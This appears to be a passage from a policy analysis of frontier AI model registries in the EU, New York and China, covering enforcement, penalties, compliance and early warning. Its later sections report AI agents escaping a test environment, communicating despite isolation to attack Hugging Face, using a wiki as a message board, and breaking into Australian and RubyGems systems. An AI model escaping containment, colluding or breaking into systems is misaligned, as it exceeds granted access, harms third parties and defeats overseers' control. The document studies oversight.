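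There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing or misusing entries from an AI registry. These registries are new, however, and similar government records have attracted intruders. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. In January 2024 an intruder got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the files, but warned companies that the intruder might have seen them.

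The chemical case is the closer comparison, because companies had described their own defences to the government. Under the 2024 design, a frontier developer would likewise tell the government how it protects its model weights.

Intruders can now be AI systems as well as people, and a registry of frontier models could become a target for the systems it lists. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal among recent incidents involving OpenAI's models.

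Collecting less information is the surest protection against theft, but it also leaves officials knowing less. A thief who stole the EU's short notifications might get little more than compute estimates and contact details. Governments could instead keep the most dangerous information out of the central database by having an official read a developer's full security plan at the company's offices and record only the date and the conclusion. China's filing system creates a different risk. Companies give officials test accounts without the usual outer filters, and anyone who stole a working account could use the model itself.

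### Sharing between American states

Several states will soon receive reports from the same companies at different times. New York, which has a shorter deadline, might receive an incident report 12 days before California does. States without a frontier AI law may receive nothing.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The idea suits New York well because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and its law already lets the office send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other governmental entities.

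California and Illinois, the other two states with frontier laws, would be harder to include. California's reports go to its emergency office, and KPMG notes that Illinois has also put an emergency-management agency in charge. Both agencies would need access to a system built for financial regulators and permission to send anything back. LawAI says California may "only arguably" share incident reports with other states, and finds no authority for it to share the summaries of internal risks.

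Even when a report is sent through a secure platform, the recipient's public-records law can determine who may read it. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but it cannot change another state's. A journalist who is refused a report in New York might be able to get it from another state. LawAI therefore wants California to share reports with federal agencies and other states under equivalent confidentiality protections. It also wants the state to be able to send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, which current law does not allow.

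Future federal rules could make sharing more important. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards. New York would still get copies of incident reports, but California's law does not require copies, so the state might have to rely on the federal government to pass them on.

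### Sharing across borders

European officials may already know things about American models that American officials don't. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office as well as the public. LawAI notes that US state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents, and that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts.

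The European Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only where necessary, and only under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The United States would need one agency with clear authority to receive the material and keep it from rival companies, which is difficult while US states require reporting and the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

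Countries would also need to describe models in the same way. If one government counts synthetic data towards training compute and another does not, their entries for the same model could appear to describe different ones. McKernon and colleagues recommend common standards, and suggest that one country could eventually accept a registration made in another. A shared identifier for each model would be a modest start, because officials could confirm they were discussing the same system without exchanging secrets.

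The IAEA shows that even hostile governments can report sensitive information to a common body. But its members rely on treaties and inspectors, and a government that shared details of its companies' best models would want similar assurance that others were reporting honestly. The United States has not said publicly how much it would share. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models, so it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

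## How false and missing entries are found and punished

If a company never registers, or registers but leaves out a model, officials have no entry to check and need evidence from elsewhere. This is a particular problem for New York's register, because a company that decides its models used fewer than 10^26 operations files nothing, so it never has to put that claim in writing.

### Estimating compute from outside

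The easiest check is to look at public estimates of a released model's training compute. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate must be about five times the threshold before officials can be 95% sure that the model passed it. The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so an estimate of 5 × 10^26 would be good evidence that a model passed it, while one of 1.5 × 10^26 would only justify asking the developer.

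This method can catch a developer that grossly understates the size of a famous model, but it can't detect a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### What cloud and chip suppliers know

Large training runs need equipment that somebody has to sell, rent out and power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or just over three months on 30,000 chips. A cloud company that rented out those chips would have billing records for them.

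Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could keep such records for governments, check what their customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers, but it does not appear to have finished the rule. McKernon and colleagues' registry design would make it easy to check registry entries against cloud records, because developers would have to name their cloud provider.

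Suppliers can see how many chips a customer uses more easily than what it uses them for. Answering millions of users' questions takes a lot of computing, so a developer could hide a training job on a cluster that mostly serves customers. It could also divide the work between two cloud companies, each of which would see only half. Some frontier developers, such as Google, own their data centres and design their own chips, so there may be no independent supplier to ask. Supplier reports would work best against newcomers that suddenly rent an enormous cluster, and these are also the companies officials are least likely to know about.

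### Employees, auditors and inspectors

When a company uses a model only internally, employees are often the only people who could reveal that its entry is missing. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers as a result.

Legal protection for those employees varies. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who would know about a large run. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. The amended RAISE Act, as printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York would have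 to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

An auditor could test whether a register is complete without waiting for someone to come forward, by taking a developer's computing logs, picking out the largest jobs and asking which entry each one belongs to. Checking only the listed models would not reveal missing ones. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and Snyder wants them to have enough technical knowledge that companies can't "run circles around them". He noted that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days to work and limited access to company information. An auditor with so little time would probably have to accept the company's own list of models.

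Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model without the company's consent, either itself or through experts it appoints, and can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can do this to judge compliance when the company's written answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. But it must first know that the model exists. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's AI office no express power to inspect or audit a developer.

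Chinese officials already inspect AI companies on site. In a Guangdong case summarised by MLex in 2025, inspectors visited the operator of an app that had produced indecent audio and text, found its content review inadequate, removed the service and issued a warning. In April 2026, inspections led China's internet regulator, the CAC, to summon the operators of three ByteDance products that had not properly labelled AI-generated content (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Both cases concerned what the products showed to users. Searching a company's data centre for an undeclared model would require quite different skills.

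### Making buyers check

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. A business that used a large model without checking that it was registered could be fined, so an unregistered developer would lose its customers even if no official investigated it. Small violations would bring modest fines, but a large company could be fined a substantial share of its annual turnover for a serious one. The government would focus on makers of phones, search engines and other software rather than members of the public who used a chatbot.

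They compare this to E-Verify, a US system employers use to check that new staff may legally work in the country. The advantage is that the state needs fewer investigators. McKernon and colleagues note that the number of auditors limits what the American tax authority can enforce, and an AI office would have the same problem.

The scheme gives developers a strong reason to register models they want to sell, but no reason to register models they keep for their own research. Customers also cannot tell whether an entry is true. New York has not adopted the scheme. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not "frontier developers" under the state's law.

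### Apple's app store in China

China comes closest to a working version of this scheme, although app stores do most of the checking there. According to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, the deep-synthesis rules require a store to verify an app's filing status and security assessment before listing it.

In November 2026 Apple added a page for this to App Store Connect, the website through which developers submit their apps. According to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese outlet IT Home, it works as follows:

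- It applies to apps offered in mainland China that generate or synthesise content, including chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces.
- New apps must provide the information when the developer submits them, and existing apps have until 31 January 2027.
- A developer that uses another company's technology may have to add an authorisation or usage agreement to its filing details.
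- If a feature needs a security assessment, the developer can upload the records and the report.

The usage agreement is the most useful of these documents for catching false entries, because it lets Apple see whether the supplier agreed to the use. Without it, a small developer could copy the filing number of a well-known model and attach it to an app that ran on a different one. But a developer could still sign an agreement with a filed provider and later send its users' questions to another model, and the documents Apple checks would not show the change.

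Apple has acted on such rules before. Two weeks before China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, it removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store, according to Shen in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Apple told one developer that its app was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permits" to operate in China, Gizmodo reported. The removals kept a foreign model out of those apps without the Chinese government having to deal with its maker, OpenAI.

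Apple has good reason to cooperate with officials, who can threaten its own business. In *Communication Message*, a 2026 notice about privacy rules, Apple told a developer that a Chinese ministry would demand its app's removal unless it complied by 20 April. Apple also had to file its own AI. Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) reported in July that Apple Intelligence had completed its filing through a Shanghai subsidiary, alongside on-device services from six other phone makers, including Samsung.

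Local regulators also use app stores for enforcement. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reported that Shanghai's internet regulator had told stores to take down 54 apps and had penalised three websites that refused to change their practices. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that an earlier campaign in the city covered six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services, and that platforms removed about 2,700 AI agents. These figures show that removal is common, but they don't show how many unregistered services the regulators found, because neither report separates missing filings from other offences such as cloning people's voices.

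App stores are a good place to enforce China's rules because the duty to file begins when a service reaches the public. They would be much less useful to the EU or New York because the models that are hardest to find there have no app.

### The size of the penalties

The penalties vary widely. The table lists the main ones for frontier models in the EU, for New York's disclosure statement, and for algorithm filings under China's 2022 provisions.

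| | Failing to register | False information | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| New York | $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessment | $1,000 a day until corrected | Perhaps a court order under other state law |
| China | A warning and an order to correct; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company refuses or the case is serious | Cancellation of the filing, with the same fine in serious cases | Suspending the service |

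New York's duty begins at annual revenue of $500 million. A developer with that revenue would pay $365,000 for a full year of daily penalties, or 0.073% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay the same amount, or 0.00073%. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion, though the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider yet.

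A provider that fails to enter a high-risk system in the EU's public database faces the same maximum fine of 3% or €15 million, but national authorities impose it.

China's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, is trivial for a large company, so losing access to customers is the more serious penalty. According to the Guangdong regulator's report for the second quarter of 2025, which covered all kinds of internet companies, officials fined 12 operators and removed 42 apps from stores.

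The abandoned US reporting scheme relied on criminal law. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to provide the required information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. New York's fine would exceed that amount after eleven days, but an executive is likely to take the possibility of prison seriously.

McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a university team would barely affect a large company. They cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009, equal to 4.6% of its turnover, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty, about 1.9% of its sales revenue. But Pfizer had promoted drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen had installed software to cheat emissions tests. Fines for such serious misconduct are weak evidence that governments would fine a company billions for a missing registry entry.

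### Could New York's larger fines apply?

New York may have stronger penalties than the daily one. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the AI office can impose the daily penalty after notice and a hearing, "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the same article. It can also demand an amount equal to the assessments a company owes towards the office's costs. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers shared that equally, each share would be $1 million, nearly three times a year of daily penalties.

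The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets out the attorney general's power to sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It lists four grounds:

- failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the article requires
- making certain false or misleading statements
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with the company's own safety framework

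These fines apply to a failure to register only if the first ground covers it. It seems to, because a disclosure statement is a document the article requires, and a company that files it online transmits it to the office. The words "in addition to" in section 1428 also suggest that legislators expected penalties to be combined.

A developer could answer that section 1428 uses the word "filed" for a statement, while the law uses "transmit" for other documents, such as the summaries of risk from internal use. It could also argue that legislators would be unlikely to create a special penalty of $1,000 a day if the attorney general could already seek $1 million. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office and the attorney general each enforce certain provisions, and EconoTimes likewise links the office to disclosure and the attorney general to missing reports. Neither account settles whether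 the two sets of penalties can overlap.

The larger fines probably apply. The natural meaning of "transmit" covers filing, and the daily penalty still has a purpose if the office can impose it without going to court. A first fine of $1 million plus a year of daily penalties would equal 0.273% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

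False entries are slightly harder to punish. The second ground covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's safety framework, so it doesn't cover a false list of owners. The attorney general would have to argue that a false disclosure statement is not a "compliant" document. The person who submitted it might also face prosecution, since New York's penal law makes it a crime to knowingly offer a false document for filing with a public office.

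A court order could worry a large developer more than any of these fines. Section 1428 makes it illegal to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently acting illegally. The RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. A judge might well hesitate to shut down a widely used service over a missing statement, but the company could end the case at any time by filing one. RAISE Act 2.0 would expressly let the attorney general seek court orders against dangerous activities, including limits on a model's release in New York.

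### How well companies comply with other registers

No one appears to have measured compliance with a registry of frontier models. Studies of three older disclosure schemes give some idea of what to expect.

The best evidence comes from medicine. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing the main data collection. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used monthly downloads of the register from March 2018 to September 2019 to identify 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of these trials on time and 64% in total. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any, and compliance was not improving.

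The odds of compliance were about twelve times higher for sponsors that ran many trials than for those that ran few. That is encouraging for a frontier registry, since its members would be large companies with legal departments. But outsiders could do this study only because sponsors had registered their trials publicly in advance, so anyone could work out when the results were due. The EU's early notifications could create a similar record, but only officials can see them.

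New York City's law on hiring algorithms lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, which makes violations hard to detect. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not calculate a compliance rate, because an employer that posted nothing may have decided that its software has too little influence on hiring to count, and outsiders can't tell that employer from one that is breaking the law. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

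The city's enforcement was also weak. When New York's state comptroller audited it in 2025, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Britain's register of algorithms in government carries no penalties. In January 2025, almost a year after it became compulsory for central departments, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in it. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies were already using AI, although not every tool would have needed a record. The number of records rose to about 80 during 2025, after newspapers and the committee drew attention to the gap.

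These low figures probably overstate the risk that a leading AI company would fail to register at all. There are so few likely companies that New York's AI office can telephone each of them. A missing name on a list of ten is much easier to notice than a missing audit among thousands of employers. A company that sells to banks and governments also has a reputation to protect.

Missing models are harder to detect than missing developers. A developer may register promptly as a company but then decide that an internal system is only a research prototype, or that a training run falls just short of the threshold. Officials and journalists would have no list of expected models to compare with the registry. The same is true of the software used by New York City's employers, and a regulator that relied on a developer's own judgement could expect similar gaps.

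### Foreign developers and open weights

A government has the least power over a developer with no staff, offices or money in its territory. The EU tries to solve this by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Officials then have someone to write to, but the representative can resign, and collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would still be difficult. China's 2023 rules let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) call for technical measures against foreign services that break them, which in practice means blocking those services.

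In both places the main threat is exclusion from the market. This should work on a company like Apple, which has a great deal to lose in China, but a foreign developer that does not want local customers can ignore it. If such a developer trains a powerful model abroad and uses it only there, other countries will have to learn of it from the developer's government or suppliers, or from their own intelligence services.

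Openly released weights are even harder to control, although they are easier to check. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so its developer would find it difficult to lie about its size. An outsider who also knows the number of training tokens can estimate the training compute.

Punishing the developer of an unregistered open model may achieve little, because others already have copies. Under McKernon and colleagues' scheme, a government could forbid businesses to use the model and require cloud companies and model-sharing sites to check that a model is registered before hosting it. That would keep the unregistered model out of most commercial products in the country, but it would not stop criminals or foreign companies from running copies on their own machines.

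Modified copies of a model make checks against the registry unreliable. A registry could record a fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code calculated from the file, so that a host could recognise a registered model automatically. But changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint, and people routinely fine-tune open models and publish the results under new names. A host would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar file was a harmless variant of a registered model or a new model that should have had its own entry. It could compare the two files' weights, but they would show no resemblance if a developer had trained the new model from scratch on the registered model's answers.

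## Do registries give early warning or only paperwork

Officials can learn from a registry that a powerful model is coming, sometimes months before anyone outside the company can use it. They are much less likely to learn from it that a model has broken into someone else's computers. When OpenAI's agents did this several times in 2026, governments found out from the company or from outside researchers. Officials would have learned little about what had gone wrong even from a complete and accurate registry entry. Registries are more useful for routine supervision, such as knowing which companies to question.

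### When officials would first hear of a model

Suppose the developer in the compute example has revenue of $600 million and sells its products in the United States, the EU and China. It has already registered in New York because of an earlier model. Its next model goes through these stages in 2027:

- **1 February:** the developer finishes estimating the model's total training compute.
- **1 April:** the main training run begins. It lasts 90 days at a constant rate.
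- **10 April:** the model passes 10^25 FLOP, after about nine days.
- **29 June:** the main run ends at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **3 July:** the model passes 10^26 FLOP during nine days of further training.
- **12 July:** the company's staff start using the model for their own research.
- **10 December:** the company releases the model.

| Scheme | When officials first hear of this model | What they learn |
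|---|---|---|
| EU notification | By 15 February, six weeks before training | Estimated compute and the method behind the estimate |
| US Commerce Department's abandoned proposal | By 15 April, two weeks into training | That the run is under way, then answers to officials' questions |
| New York's quarterly risk summaries | By about 12 October, after three months of internal use | Any catastrophic risk from internal use that the developer has assessed |
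| US voluntary review | Up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model, if the company takes part | Results of the government's own cyber tests |
| China's large-model filing | Before 10 December, in time for two levels of review | Documents, and access to the model for testing |
| McKernon and colleagues' 2024 design | Before 10 December | A detailed description |
| New York's disclosure statement | Possibly never | Nothing about the model |

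The EU would receive notice almost ten months before release and five months before the company's staff began using the model. Even if the two-week deadline ran only from the day the model passed 10^25 FLOP, the notice would be due on 24 April, more than seven months before release. New York's registry staff would have the developer's address throughout this period. Chinese officials would learn of the model much later than the EU, but they would then examine it.

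An early notice is useful only if officials use the extra time. In February the Commission would know one number and whom to contact. It could use the following months to arrange tests, find specialists and ask how the company planned to contain the model. It has the legal power to do some of this. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release.

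So far the EU has been slower than its legal timetable would allow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier, so some companies were already using it when ENISA began its tests. It is not public whether Anthropic had notified the Commission before training the model. Much of the delay came before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the next comparable model will be a fairer test of the EU's speed.

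Changes after release are easier to miss. Suppose that in February 2028 the developer trains the model further, using another 10% of its original compute, and the new version is much better at finding software flaws. The Commission would still treat it as the same model and require no new notification. Under the 2024 design, the increase would be too small to need a new entry, and the developer could wait up to six months to update the old one. New York would require the developer to publish a transparency report if the change was substantial, but its register would stay the same.

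### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models that broke into part of Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack.

A registry would have shown officials that OpenAI had a large model, and under the 2024 design it might also have shown the model's earlier test results. But that design's security questions are about protecting weights, training data and source code from theft, and none of its questions covers whether a model can get out of a test environment. Its entries also describe models, not how many copies are running, so a single entry could cover all 1,200 agents.

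Adding a question about containment would have helped only a little. OpenAI presumably believed that its test environment was secure, so an honest answer would have wrongly reassured officials. Someone would have had to try to break out of the environment to find the weakness.

The Commerce Department's quarterly questions might have worked better than a fixed form, because officials could have asked about internet access during hacking tests once they realised it was a danger. The EU's AI Office has since done something similar. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, it asked developers about external evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

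According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's article, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In both cases, officials asked detailed questions about containment only after models had escaped.

The EU's rules also may not cover such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in the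 future. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could receive notice of a model before training and still lack clear authority over the tests in which the model is most likely to do harm.

### Incident reports can also fail

Another case suggests that a duty to report incidents does not guarantee prompt reports. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks before the public confirmation.

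On 11 September, researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, "OpenAI did not report a security incident"). The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but according to Euractiv it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be.

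A registry would not have revealed the RubyGems attack either. It could have helped afterwards if the AI Office had been able to look up which model was responsible and which other companies were using it. The EU's short notifications would let the office identify the model only if the developer's internal name for it matched the one in the record, and they do not cover which other companies use it.

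### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had no registry of frontier models in 2026, so the Medicare breach gives some idea of what one might have changed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was working on an ordinary request to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

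OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

| Stage | Length | Could a registry have shortened it? |
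|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | No |
| From OpenAI's record until its email | At least 29 days | Only if it came with a deadline for reporting incidents |
| From the email until senior officials knew | 9 days | Probably, by a few days |

The process took 92 days. A registry office would have given OpenAI an obvious place to send its warning, and staff there would have been more likely to recognise its importance than someone sorting through a public inbox. But Services Australia would still have needed time to confirm the flaw, which it did five days after the email. A known contact would therefore have saved less than a tenth of the 92 days.

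A reporting deadline could have saved more time. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, and the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. The rule would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Officials could have shortened that period only by making sure OpenAI monitored its agents more closely.

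The registry entry itself would probably not have raised any alarm. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. An entry filed at release would have described a different version of the model, with safeguards. The request to research medical spending also would not have looked dangerous on any form.

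### What unreleased models can already do

Some of the surprises of 2026 were research results rather than break-ins. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first.

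If both companies had filed compute estimates before training these models, officials would have known that large models were coming, but not that the models would find flaws in cryptography. The developers themselves could not have known that until they ran the tests.

The cryptography case also shows that a government can get an important warning without a registry if companies choose to give one. Other governments had less reason to expect a warning. A registry that included unreleased models would at least have let their officials know there was a model to ask about.

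### Do officials use the entries?

There is little public evidence that officials act on what they read in a registry. China has the longest experience with registries, and its 2021 guidelines on algorithms instructed authorities to punish violations discovered through filing, according to Pi and colleagues. But neither their study nor the earlier one by Sheehan and Du describes a case in which Chinese officials found a danger by reading an existing entry and then intervened.

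Chinese officials test large models during the filing process and make companies correct them. App stores also remove apps that lack a filing number. Neither practice provides much evidence about the value of the thousands of entries already in the system, because the officials are responding to their own tests and the app stores are responding to a missing entry.

Cornelißen reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers, mostly companies with which it had not been in informal contact. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, says those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The office must therefore have had some list of companies and some way to tell which had the most powerful models.

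The office may have taken part of that list from notifications, but it could also have compiled it from public estimates of training compute and the signatories of the Code of Practice. Neither Cornelißen nor Mätzler connects the requests to the notifications, so this is at best a possible example of officials using a registry.

Some of the clearest evidence that registries are used comes from outside government. Pi and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by Amnesty International UK that drew on the British register to examine how the police use algorithms. Amnesty could do this only because the British records are public and fairly detailed, unlike the EU's notifications or the confidential part of a Chinese filing.

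Officials may be using their registries even though no cases are public. If an official noticed a problem in a confidential entry and had the company fix it, nobody would normally publish the story. Still, a government that asks for more information should be able to show that it uses what it already has. Without revealing any company's secrets, it could publish how many entries each year led to a question, a test or a correction.

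### The best case for registries

A list of covered companies is most useful just after something goes wrong at one of them. Once officials understood how OpenAI's agents had escaped, other developers needed to check their own test environments for the same weakness. An office with a current registry could warn all of them in an afternoon. Without one, it might reach well-known companies but overlook a newer developer running similar tests.

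Registries also provide trend data, although the Chinese registry shows that it can be misleading. Pi and colleagues found that registrations surged from mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. The five organisations with the most entries had a combined 105, less than 2% of the total. The number of entries was a poor guide to the strongest developers, because it placed Tencent far ahead of DeepSeek.

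Compute figures would give a more useful trend. If the largest planned training run grew tenfold in a year, officials could expect more capable models and start hiring specialists and preparing tests before those models existed. A sharp rise across several companies would be strong evidence of such a trend, though officials could learn little from a single company's figure about what its model could do.

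A registry also gives officials a starting point for asking questions. Sheehan and Du compare China's registry to the government's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders often called futile. Officials slowly learned how the technology and the industry worked and tightened their control. Pi and colleagues note that in 2025 the government attached its new rules on labelling AI-generated content to the existing registration procedure.

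Many people would regard China's control of the internet as a reason to oppose a registry, but follow-up questions can be valuable in any legal system. In the EU, a company that gives a false or incomplete answer to a formal request faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify the Commission of a model. The company therefore has more reason to be careful with that answer than with a blog post.

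Registration may also change what companies do before any official reads the entry. Pi and colleagues point out that preparing and maintaining records can reshape an organisation's procedures. The EU's rule makes developers estimate their compute before training, and China's requires them to name an employee responsible for the algorithm. These improvements are small, but they do not require a regulator with many staff.

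Supporters can add that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could lock in bad policy and waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. AEI likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support collecting information, but neither shows that a registry is the best way to do it. California has adopted compulsory transparency without a registry.

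### The best case against

The basic weakness of a registry is that it relies on what developers report about themselves. They may leave out embarrassing facts, but the problem would remain even if they were all honest because, as Sheehan and Du note, developers often cannot explain why their own systems make particular decisions. A developer can report exactly how many operations it used to train a model and still not know that the model will break into a government website while looking for spending figures.

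Officials may also struggle to understand what they receive. Pi and colleagues doubt whether Chinese authorities can fully verify the detailed technical submissions they demand. California's expert working group on frontier AI listed a shortage of government resources for monitoring reports among the likely difficulties of incident reporting, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

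The shortage of specialists matters more for a registry than for incident reports. An incident report at least points officials to a particular problem, but officials can't tell which of a hundred registry entries deserves a specialist's time unless they also have test results or complaints to compare them with. The EU's AI Office has started to build some of these sources. Mätzler reports that it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

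Registration can also make people feel safer than they are. Pi and colleagues describe critics who call some registers "transparency theater" because the registers appear open without helping anyone understand or challenge a system. They also cite research showing that disclosure can create unwarranted trust. A New York legislator who sees every leading developer on the public list might conclude that the state is watching their models closely, when the list shows only that the companies have filed their corporate details.

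This is a serious objection to a registry that stands alone, but officials could easily reduce the danger by stating on the public list that they have not tested the models or approved their release. It would be harder to stop politicians from citing a registry as a reason to delay inspections or stronger reporting rules.

The cost to smaller companies is a weaker objection to registries of frontier models than to registries of AI in general. Pi and colleagues conclude that most organisations in China's algorithm registry are small, and a small company may have to prepare a long self-assessment for a modest chatbot. But a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP can afford to send the Commission a compute estimate.

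The larger burden may be on officials' time. Very few people can judge whether a test environment is secure or a risk assessment is sound. If officials in a new office spend their first year designing forms and chasing late updates, they will have less time to test models. A short registry entry that software can check for missing answers would leave them more time for work that requires an expert.
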